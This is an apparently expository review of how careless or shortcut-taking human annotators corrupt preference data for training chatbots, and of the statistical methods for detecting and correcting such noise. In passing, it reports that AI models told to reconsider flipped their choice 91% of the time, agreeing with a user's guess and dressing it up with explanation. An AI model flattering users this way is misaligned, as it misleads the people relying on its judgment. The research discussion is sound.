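The first test of the corrected loss used film reviews. A language model was given the opening words of a review and trained to continue them positively. The researchers scored how positive each text was with an existing program, kept only pairs of reviews with clearly different scores, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. With ordinary training, the reviews averaged 0.99 out of 1 on the clean labels and 0.88 after the reversals. The corrected loss brought the average back to 0.99. When the researchers trained a separate reward model first, the average was 0.78 without the correction and 0.94 with it.

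Recovering this well from an effort rate of 0.2 is impressive, but telling a glowing review from a hostile one is easy for most people, and the 10,000 training pairs were probably far more than needed. The researchers also knew how many labels were wrong because they had reversed those labels themselves.

They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data without changing the labels, so any errors came from real people. The correction helped less here. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and an AI judge, ordinary training improved the win rate by 46% over the starting model, and corrected training by 51%. Of the four error rates they tried, 10% worked best. That would mean η = 0.8 if every error came from a coin flip, but some were probably honest disagreements.

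Another approach is to discard doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs to which their large reward model gave clearly different scores. This helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random reversals, which were just as common on clear pairs. Discarding close pairs would therefore help against people who guess when a choice is hard, but not against people whose attention lapses at random. It also requires a trustworthy reward model, which a company with careless annotators may not have.

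*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a newer method that doesn't assume every label is equally likely to be wrong. The method uses the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was reversed, and the paper's examples of causes include distracted annotators. Letting this chance vary is more realistic, but labels alone can't show whether an annotator was careless or had different tastes, so the method needs a further assumption.

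Shortcuts can also make the correction fail completely. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula requires the error rate ε to be below one half. On pairs where a shortcut has reversed the majority, more than half the labels are wrong, so correcting with the average error rate for the whole dataset won't fix them, even if that average is accurate.

### Errors that people really make

Researchers usually count a label as wrong if it disagrees with an expert, another model or the majority. Their estimates of the error rate in the same data can differ widely. For Anthropic's dialogue dataset, Wu suggests that 10% to 15% of labels are wrong, Im and Li cite 25% to 30%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%.

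Wu's estimate seems too low. It is based on Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the company's annotators about 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 25% of pairs. If many of the "clean" labels were already wrong, the models Wu trained on them had less accuracy to lose than models trained on careful labels would have.

If every error came from annotators flipping a coin instead of reading, an estimate of 39% would mean that they had read only 22% of the pairs. Honest disagreement is a more likely explanation for much of that 39%. The same paper flags 48% of the labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which would make them almost random. Yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model with an error rate of only 26% on that dataset. No model could match nearly random labels that often, so the two figures can't both describe random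 mistakes.

Real labels can be less accurate than random ones. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels for two sets of simulated robot-hand movements contradicted the task's true reward 60% and 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Unless the samples were small, the annotators must have shared some other standard for good movements or been misled by the same cue. Careful viewers could have made the same mistake if the better movement looked worse on video.

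The researchers then reversed labels at random on a different set of tasks and found that performance fell as the share of reversals approached 50%. They concluded that the quality of human labels was the main limit on their method with the robot hand. That may be true, but random reversals poorly simulate labelers who are wrong more often than right, because adding more of those labelers would make the result worse.

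### Length and confident wording

Low effort could explain the well-known biases in preference data towards longer answers and more confident ones, but both biases have other explanations.

Even with the original labels, Wu's reward models gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score. The correlation rose to 0.22 when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and to 0.29 at 30%. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, yet length and score had a rank correlation of 0.39.

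Random reversals don't favour long answers, so this increase probably came from the reward model itself, which relied on an easy feature as the information about quality disappeared. Careless annotators could therefore make a chatbot wordier even if none of them used length as a shortcut, so a company can't treat a wordy chatbot as proof that its annotators chose answers by length.

Length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores at a correlation of 0.16, and about 8% at 0.29. Further training can exaggerate even a small bias like this, because a chatbot can usually add another paragraph more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

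Confident wording may be harder to deal with than length. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people judged answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies. The paper presents preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes chatbots more assertive.

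An annotator who skims may well trust a confident tone instead of checking the facts, but one who reads every word and doesn't know the subject may do the same.

None of these experiments varied annotators' effort, so they can't show how much of either bias low effort causes. A company could find out by giving similar annotators the same pairs, but giving some of them more time or a reason to take care. If that group chose fewer long or overconfident answers, low effort would be part of the problem. If both groups chose the same answers, annotators would probably need more expertise or clearer instructions.

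### Evidence that disagreement can be harmless

Labels that look wrong don't always lead to worse training. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walking figure to stand, walk and run. More than 2,000 people compared short clips of its movements, with fifty people judging each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer as the pair's label. For comparison, they trained the figure on labels calculated from the task's true reward.

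In the first round, people's labels matched the calculated ones on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and only 58% for running. Yet the figure performed slightly better on all three tasks when trained on the human labels. Every calculated label marked one clip as better, even when neither looked much like walking, while the human labels included ties. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these weaker preferences helped at that stage. A tie between two almost equal clips counts as a mismatch but probably does little harm.

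Over the ten rounds of labelling, human and calculated labels led to nearly the same average performance, but after the last round the figure trained on human labels did worse. At standing, it reached 61% of the performance of a figure trained on the true reward, while the one trained on calculated labels reached 96%. The difference was smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%). By then the clips were closer to what the researchers wanted, and people were apparently less able to tell which of two was better. The same could happen with chatbots as both answers in a typical pair improve.

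Agreement between people was also a poor guide to useful labels. It rose from very low to moderate during training, although the human labels were least useful at the end. In a separate test after the first round, the researchers trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement. For walking, this gave 56% of the reference performance, compared with 87% for pairs chosen at random and 49% for the pairs with the least agreement.

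The experiment is good evidence against judging a dataset only by how often its labels match a reference. It is weaker evidence that carelessness is harmless, because taking the most common of 50 answers removes most random mistakes, and few companies would pay 50 people to compare the same two answers. If careful people choose the better clip 73% of the time and η is 0.5, a single label is right 62% of the time, while a majority of 50 is right about 94% of the time.

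### When many annotators ask the same chatbot

An annotator who secretly asks a chatbot to choose may give better labels than one who flips a coin. In the figures Gao and colleagues collected, crowd workers disagreed with the reference choice on 19% to 37% of pairs from one benchmark, and AI judges on 15% to 34%. If only a few annotators use the chatbot and its mistakes differ from those of the others, its labels might improve the pool.

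Low-effort labels become a problem when many annotators use the same chatbot, because they then make the same mistakes. Suppose the chatbot chooses the worse of two answers, which 30% of careful annotators would also choose. If a share f of annotators copy the chatbot and the rest are careful, the worse answer gets f + 0.3(1 − f) of the labels. This is a majority once f exceeds about 29%, slightly less than the share of crowd workers (about 30%) who used language models for a writing task when nobody mentioned AI.

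Shared mistakes also limit what a company gains from asking more people about the same pair. If any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 30% of annotators copy the same chatbot, the chance that two annotators chosen at random both do so is 9%. Taking this as the correlation, which is roughly right if the chatbot always gives the same answer and errs about as often as people do, three labels are worth about 2.5 independent ones. A thousand are worth only 11.

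Most companies collect only a few labels for each pair, so they would lose little in this way. A bigger risk is that the chatbot makes the same kind of mistake on thousands of different pairs. A reward model can learn a chatbot's bias toward long or confident answers, whereas coin flips give it no pattern to learn. Collecting more pairs would then reinforce that bias. The noise corrections would not help much, since they rely on errors being random or following a pattern that the company can model.

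One reason to buy human labels, when AI-made ones are so much cheaper, is to learn where people disagree with AI models. The company would also lose this information if its annotators were passing on a chatbot's opinions. The human labels would then agree with the AI-made ones, and the company might conclude that it no longer needs people.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion isn't necessarily safer. Wu had AI models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. An annotator who guesses and then tells a chatbot which answer they prefer will probably get agreement and a written explanation that makes the guess look careful.

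## Checking one annotator's work

A company can try to identify careless annotators instead of trying to repair a dataset full of careless labels. It already records who chose which answer, but most choices have no agreed right answer to compare them with. In Harkins and Jackson's experiment, making each person's work identifiable did not increase effort when there was no standard to judge it against.

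Companies therefore compare a label with a substitute for the right answer. The substitute can be an expert's label for the same pair, the annotator's own label from another day, or the answer to a question so easy that careful people almost never disagree.

### Expert audits

In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of one annotator's labels to decide whether that person is working carefully enough. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat this as a choice between two possibilities. The annotator either judges no more than, say, 80% of pairs with care, which would earn a penalty, or meets a target such as 95%. The expert can err by passing a careless annotator or failing a careful one.

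Liu and colleagues calculated how rare these mistakes could possibly be. They generously assumed that the expert knows exactly what share of careful people would choose each answer. Even then, the two error rates must add up to at least

½ × e^(−nD)

where n is the number of labels inspected and D measures how much one label reveals about which kind of annotator gave it. D is large when the pairs are clear and tiny when they are close. Suppose the expert has to tell an annotator with an effort rate η of 0.8 from one with η = 1, with error rates that add up to 10%. If 98% of careful people agree on each pair, this takes at least 15 labels. If 73% agree, as on the jumper question, it takes at least 310. If only 55% agree, it takes about 8,000, because the careful annotator then chooses the more popular answer 55% of the time and the less careful one 54%.

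Liu and colleagues applied their formula to four published datasets, using reward models or existing scores to estimate how clear the winner was in each pair. For three of the datasets, the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company reviews the work weekly, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling, but someone would then have to check the experts' work.

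Real experts don't know what share of people would choose each answer. They usually label the pair themselves and count how often the annotator agrees. If careless annotators flip coins, the expected rate is

P(annotator agrees with expert) = (1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ ("c-bar") measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. For a single pair it is c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator chooses A and pₑ is the chance that the expert does; c̄ is the average over all pairs. If both are certain to choose A, c is 1. If either is evenly split, c is 0 and they agree half the time, however hard the annotator works. If the expert and careful annotators each choose A on the jumper question 73% of the time, c is 0.21, so even a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert only 61% of the time.

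The formula contains only the product of c̄ and η, so the company has to know one to work out the other. An annotator who agrees with the expert on 62% of pairs may have η = 0.8 and c̄ = 0.3, or may be fully careful (η = 1) but have slightly different tastes from the expert (c̄ = 0.24). The company can therefore easily mistake unusual taste for laziness. Careless work can also score higher than careful work on pairs where the expert disagrees with most people. If the expert chose the hot-water answer 73% of the time, careful annotators would agree with the expert 39% of the time, while annotators who flipped a coin would agree 50% of the time.

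One solution is to audit people's reasons instead of their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project in which 3,603 annotators in five countries compared chatbot answers. The researchers told them to go by their own opinions alone, so an expert had no grounds for overruling a choice. But annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors rated samples of these explanations as high, medium or low quality. A reason can show care even when the preference is unusual. If someone says they chose B for its advice on dried stains, and adds that anyone with a wool jumper knows to avoid hot water, they have clearly read the answer.

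The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks. But the median annotator made only 67 comparisons, too few for a reliable audit on most of Liu and colleagues' datasets, and would have explained only about 19 of them. The researchers also set a standard for groups of 500 annotators, which could start the main work after the training phase only if auditors rated at least 85% of a group's sampled explanations as medium or high quality. A group that large provides plenty of evidence about its average quality, but a careless member can go unnoticed among the other 499, much as people could in the loafing experiments.

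### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose that companies use self-consistency checks instead. The company shows an annotator some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. Unusual tastes no longer count against anyone, because the annotator is compared only with themselves. The expected rate is

P(the two labels match) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ ("delta") allows for careful people changing their minds. When an annotator judges a pair with care both times, the labels differ with probability δ/2. If δ is 0, careful people never contradict themselves, and if it is 1, their labels match no more often than coin flips.

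At δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator would match on 95% of repeated pairs, and one with η = 0.8 would match on 86%. If the company repeats 100 pairs and requires at least 92 matches, about 5% of the less careful annotators would pass by luck, and about 6% of the careful ones would fail.

An audit of 100 labels would be much less accurate if c̄ were 0.3. It would be near that value if each careful person, and the expert, had about a 77% chance of choosing the more popular answer on each pair. The two annotators would then agree with the expert on 65% and 62% of pairs, and even the best pass mark would misclassify about 38% of annotators of each kind. The expert would have to inspect about 2,600 labels to match the accuracy of 100 repeats.

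The advantage of repeats depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main economic example and tried values up to 0.2. But if the people who judged the same pairs again in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were careful both times, the 68% rate at which they gave the same judgment implies a δ of 0.64, and the 74% rate for their strong preferences implies 0.52. The table shows how many checked items would match the accuracy of the 100 repeats above in each case.

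| Check | Expected rate at η = 1 | Expected rate at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 100 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.52 | 74% | 69% | 900 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | 1,750 |
| Expert audit, c̄ = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 2,600 |

The two higher values of δ may be too pessimistic. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, and some participants may not have been careful. But other evidence also suggests that attentive people often contradict themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale. They gave identical answers the top score 46 times out of 48, so they were evidently paying attention. When they saw ordinary pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, they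 gave the same overall rating only 16 times out of 24. Repeating an exact rating is harder than repeating a choice between two answers, so this rate doesn't translate directly into a value of δ.

Repeats could still be more useful than audits where people's opinions are unsettled, because c̄ is likely to be low there too. On average, equally careful people match their own earlier choices at least as often as they match each other's. The company could also repeat only pairs on which the annotator expressed a strong preference, though that would leave the closest pairs unchecked.

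Few companies seem to check whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. Very few of the people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), all of whom work on annotation, reported measuring this. One called it "low-hanging fruit". Another noted that people's understanding of what they are judging changes as they work. A changed label can therefore be a sign of learning, for instance if the annotator has since found out that hot water shrinks wool.

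The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careless with a pair the first time will be careless with it again. If attention lapses at random instead, an annotator with η = 0.8 judges a pair carefully both times on only 64% of repeats, and the expected match rate falls from 86% to 79%. The lower rate would make carelessness easier to detect, but the company would underestimate the annotator's effort if it relied on the formula.

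The check cannot catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer. The same answer is longer both times, so this annotator matches on 100% of repeats, compared with 95% for the careful colleague. Someone who judges 60% of pairs with care and picks the longer answer on the rest would score about 97%. If the company used these scores to decide whom to keep or pay more, it would reward annotators for taking this shortcut.

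Repeating a comparison with the answers in reverse order exposes annotators who always click on the left, but not those who choose by length. Annotators who ask a chatbot to choose may also be very consistent if it gives the same answer each time.

An expert audit isn't much better at catching annotators who choose by length. If the expert prefers the longer answer on 60% of pairs, an annotator who always picks the longer answer agrees with the expert 60% of the time. With c̄ = 0.3, the audit formula would give an estimate that this annotator judged two thirds of the pairs carefully.

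### Questions with known answers

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the company mixes into the ordinary work. In their paper on these questions, Liu and colleagues give two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be almost certain, so that a wrong choice can't be a matter of taste. The question should also resemble the rest of the work, because annotators who recognized the gold questions could be careful only on those.

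The attention tests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* meet the first criterion but not the second. In one example, the user asks for an essay for a school science project. One answer is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who glances at the answers will recognize the test. These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and each annotator did ten tasks, so annotators faced about one test each on average. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more, but many annotators may have seen fewer than two.

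Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find better gold questions among the company's own unlabelled pairs. The model's scores give the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. The company selects the pairs whose probabilities are furthest from one half, and experts can remove any bad ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

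They tested this approach on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But a reward model can be confident for bad reasons. If its training labels favoured length, it may be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and an annotator who chooses by length would pass. A company could guard against this by including gold questions in which the shorter answer is better.

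Liu and colleagues also recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants and paid annotators. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the other pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to choose, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting the gold questions right. The table shows how accurately people judged the other seven pairs.

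| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question identified people who were less accurate elsewhere, and the ordinary-looking ones seemed to do it better. But each version had only 45 participants, with seven other answers from each, so the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The results also can't show whether the gold questions or the bonus made anyone work harder, because everybody faced gold questions and had the same chance of a bonus.

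It also reveals little about care on difficult pairs. The researchers chose the seven other pairs to be fairly clear, meaning that a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 90%. For the gold questions, the probability was above 99.99%. Somebody who skims would rarely miss an answer that obvious. In the version of the effort model where low effort shrinks the perceived gap between two answers, an annotator with effort 0.6 would still answer a gold question correctly 99.6% of the time. An annotator who reads 60% of pairs and flips a coin for the rest would be right about 80% of the time. With two such gold questions, 99% of the skimmers and 64% of the coin flippers would pass.

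Gold questions on which 98% of careful people agree would be more revealing than repeated pairs. About 60 of them could distinguish an annotator who reads 80% of pairs from one who reads everything, roughly as well as 100 repeated pairs could at δ = 0.1. Distinguishing an annotator who skims everything at an effort of 0.8 would take about 600. Harder questions would catch more skimmers, but more careful people would also fail because they disagree with the official answer. An annotator who rejects a dangerous answer on a gold question has probably looked at it, but might still miss a dangerous detail, such as the hot water, in a list of eight friendly bullet points.

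Results on gold questions could also underestimate someone's care on hard pairs. In *PhyGround* (2026), which had annotators rate AI-generated videos for physical realism, they spent longest on the videos they disagreed about most. This is some evidence against the worry that people rush when judging gets difficult. However, the researchers had already removed annotators with a clear pattern of giving a video the same score on every quality, and a few of those who remained still tended to do this when unsure.

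Annotators can learn to recognise gold questions, a weakness that Checco, Bates and Demartini studied in 2018. AI tools can also pass many attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two AI models passed a check that only 24% of crowdworkers passed. The researchers had screened those workers, run pilots, offered a bonus for passing and designed the check to be easy to spot. If a chatbot is more likely than a person to pass a check, a company that dismisses everyone who fails may end up keeping the people who use chatbots.

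### Response times and reading behaviour

Labelling platforms can easily record how long people take, and very short times are useful evidence of shirking. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people spent about a third of a second per word on the answers they compared, or about a minute and a half for two answers of average length. The experiment's software slowed them down, but a label given five seconds after two answers of that length appear still can't be based on much reading.

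Less extreme times are hard to interpret because they depend on the difficulty of the pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a simple visual experiment in which 25 people made nearly 32,000 comparisons. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An annotator with a low average time may therefore have had easier pairs. Checking whether an annotator slows down on hard pairs might be more revealing, since someone who takes the same time over every pair may not be reading closely.

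Time can also be unrelated to accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people review annotations suggested by AI, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they got it right or wrong. They averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest, a drop that could reflect practice as well as fading effort. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether response times could show how strongly annotators preferred one answer, and found only a weak signal, even when it compared times from the same annotator.

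De Langis and colleagues recorded what annotators read by blurring the prompt and both answers, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three hundred people on Prolific were each paid $3 to judge ten pairs. The software counted a word as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, people read about 55% of the words in the answers. Some of the shortfall is normal, because readers usually pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". People read less than a tenth of the text in fewer than 2% of trials.

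The words the annotators skipped were mostly near the end, especially in the answer they rejected. Stopping early is sensible if the first paragraph is already hopeless, but it can also cause an annotator to miss a serious mistake. If the hot water appears in the last of eight bullet points, an annotator may decide before reaching it.

Reading speed and the amount of text read weren't good guides to whose labels to trust. Annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315), probably because they found the pairs harder. Both groups read almost the same share of the words (57% and 58%). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But two people who stop reading at the same point may agree because both missed the same mistake.

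De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers. People may reasonably disagree about which stain advice is better, but "What water temperature does answer B recommend?" has a right answer, so the company could use it to check whether the annotator had read that far.

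## Estimating each annotator's reliability from the pooled data

Gold questions and repeated pairs take up annotators' time, but a company can also look for carelessness in the labels it already has by comparing what different people chose on the same pairs. This requires a record of who gave each label, and some pairs need labels from several people. Two people are not enough, because if they disagreed, their labels wouldn't show which of them was careless.

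### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. A company can apply it to annotators by starting with a rough guess at the right answers and using that guess to estimate each annotator's error rate. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps.

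Suppose Ana and Ben read ten pairs carefully, while Cal clicks at random.

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 4 |
| Ana and Ben agree, Cal differs | 4 |
| Ana and Cal agree, Ben differs | 1 |
| Ben and Cal agree, Ana differs | 1 |

The company first assumes that the majority is always right. By that standard, Ana and Ben are each right on nine of the ten pairs and Cal is right on six. The 60% overstates Cal's reliability, because Ana and Ben disagreed on two of those six pairs and Cal's random click created the majority.

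The company then uses these scores to reconsider each answer. On the pair where Ana and Cal outvoted Ben, the majority is right if Ana and Cal are right and Ben is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054. The opposite case has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the chance that the majority is right is

0.054 / (0.054 + 0.036) = 60%

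The same calculation gives 98% for the answers where Ana and Ben outvoted Cal. The company then scores everyone again, counting a 60% answer as 0.6 of a correct label for the people who chose it and 0.4 for the person who did not. Cal's total falls from 6 to 5.24. Cal's lower score makes the two 60% answers less certain, which lowers Cal's score again.

| Stage | Ana and Ben | Cal | Chance that Cal's side is right when Ana and Ben disagree |
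|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| After one round | 89% | 52% | 52% |
| After two rounds | 89% | 51% | 51% |
| After three rounds | 89% | 50% | 50% |

Cal's vote now has no weight. The scores for Ana and Ben are less certain than they look, because the labels show only that the two agree on eight pairs out of ten, and the method divides the errors on the other two pairs equally between them. A third careful annotator would help to distinguish Ana's reliability from Ben's.

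The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can describe someone who often calls a clear winner a tie. Each round makes the recorded labels more probable under the estimates, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

### When most annotators share a shortcut

Now suppose Ana and Ben usually pick the longer answer without reading, and Cal reads everything. If the longer answer is better about half the time, the three could produce the same labels for the ten pairs. The method would again give Ana and Ben 89% and Cal 50%, although only Cal read the answers.

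The method relies on careful people resembling each other more than careless people do, since each careless person errs in their own way. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) calls this the Anna Karenina principle.

 

*Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* proves a version of the principle that competent workers give similar answers and careless ones don't. In that version, a worker's average similarity to everyone else rises roughly in line with competence. Careless annotators who choose at random fit this principle well, but those who share a preference for long answers also give similar answers.

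Trusted answers can help in estimating each annotator's reliability. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing AI models on sound and video, fixed the answers for a trusted set of items and used each annotator's errors on that set as the starting estimate. It also gave its in-house experts initial credit equivalent to 50 labels. For preference labels, the trusted set, like a set of gold questions, would need some pairs in which the shorter answer is better. It would also have to be fairly large, because if only ten pairs in a thousand have fixed answers, the other 990 can pull the reliability scores back towards the majority.

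### Careful people with minority values

An annotator who reads everything but has different preferences from the majority can also get a low score. Suppose most annotators prefer blunt answers, a minority prefer tactful ones, and this difference decides 40% of the pairs. A careful member of the minority would agree with the inferred answers only about 60% of the time, the same as someone who read a fifth of the pairs and flipped a coin for the rest.

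The method gives each vote a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the annotator's estimated accuracy. The weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so one vote from a typical member of the majority would count about as much as seven votes from the minority.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how often such scores flag the wrong people. They used two datasets that still included known spammers. In the first, 19 of the 123 people who rated items for harmful language were spammers, and in the second, 40 of the 207 people who answered a survey about their experiences of online piecework were. They ranked everyone with three common methods, including MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene, and removed the lowest scorers.

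On the survey, none of the methods sorted spammers from honest workers more accurately than keeping everyone, so at least half of the people removed were honest, wherever the researchers set the cut-off. On the harmful-language data, two of the methods helped if they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and worked best at 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers further from those of the honest annotators.

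A survey of personal opinions is an extreme case because it has no right answers. But Fleisig and colleagues also found that most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and that the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random.

Whether a company should give less weight to unusual tastes depends on why it wants people's labels. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let workers decide what "helpful" meant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that they did not filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few who supplied very poor data.

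A company that wants to keep minority views could try to model them separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions instead of one. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a varied pool requires rankings of three or more answers, so choices between two are not enough.

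### Learning reliability during training

Dawid–Skene treats each pair as a separate item. A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so a company can compare an annotator's labels with what it has learned from everyone else's labels, even on pairs that nobody else labelled.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence score β for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

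P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This model is the same as the effort model in which skimming shrinks the gap between two answers, except that β can be negative. An ideal annotator has a β of 1, a random clicker 0 and a saboteur −1. Labels from a saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer are quite useful once the company knows to reverse them. Shejole and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on real and simulated comparisons, especially when the pool contained many spammers.

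However, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The company therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether the annotators are careful or are saboteurs, so it has to assume that most of them are honest.

Two recent methods estimate reliability while training a chatbot directly on preference labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate how likely each label is to be correct:

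confidence = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Here p is the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded choice, and a is the annotator's reliability. Suppose the model gives the hot-water answer about the wool jumper a 27% chance of being preferred. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chose it, the label gets a confidence of 77%. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.6 chose it, the confidence is 36%, and training pushes the model more towards the other answer. Each annotator's new reliability is the average confidence of their labels.

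In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first apply Dawid–Skene, with a tie as a third possible answer. They then discard pairs that the method classifies as ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

Both teams trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 people, and on data that did not identify the annotators. For the anonymous data, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's, while Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as the annotator's ID. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length.

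| Method and model | Training data | Annotators identified? | Ordinary training | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral | MultiPref | Yes | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama | MultiPref | Yes | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama | MultiPref | Yes | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral | UltraFeedback prompts | No | 28.5% | 35.5% |
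| Cao and colleagues, Llama | UltraFeedback prompts | No | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama | HelpSteer2 | No | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The gains were about as large without annotators' identities as with them, so much of the benefit may come from discounting implausible or disputed labels rather than from identifying careless annotators. Huang and colleagues argue that their stand-in names captured real differences in how people scored. They may be right, but running both methods on MultiPref with the names shuffled would be a better test.

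The results also depend on how reliable annotators are assumed to be at the start. For Mistral on the UltraFeedback prompts, Cao and colleagues got 35.5% when they assumed 90% reliability, but only about 31% when they assumed 55%, 75% or 99%. All four results still beat ordinary training. Huang and colleagues' method did slightly worse than ordinary training on a few of their other tests.

There is better evidence that the reliability scores themselves can be accurate. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's choices as the truth and corrupted the labels of one or two simulated annotators by known amounts. The estimates closely followed the true reliability, including when only one of two annotators got worse. But the errors were artificial, and Cao and colleagues warn that the method could rate the wrong labels as reliable if the starting model were badly misaligned.

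Scores for real people need more caution. Annotators in MultiPref averaged 0.65 in Huang and colleagues' estimates, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. Someone who is right 65% of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting four or fewer of ten pairs right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a single score assumes a person is equally reliable in every context. An annotator may read laundry advice closely but guess about computer code.

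### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training label counted slightly more or less. The company can use this estimate instead of retraining the model without each label, which would be far too expensive for thousands of labels.

Take the earlier illustration in which 730 of 1,000 annotators chose A, and the best-fitting reward gap was 0.995. A single label for B pulls against the fitted gap with a strength of 0.73, the probability that the model gives to A. Dividing this by the number of labels and by the curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the labels hold the gap in place, gives the effect of removing it:

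0.73 / (1,000 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.0037

The gap would widen by 0.0037. Removing a label for A would narrow it by about 0.0014. An exact recalculation of the gap gives the same figures.

To know whether such a change is good or bad, the company needs a small set of labels that it trusts. The general formula is

influence of label i = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which the loss for label i changes fastest, H is the curvature of the loss over all the training labels, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss on the trusted set changes fastest. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. A company could add up the results for all of one annotator's labels.

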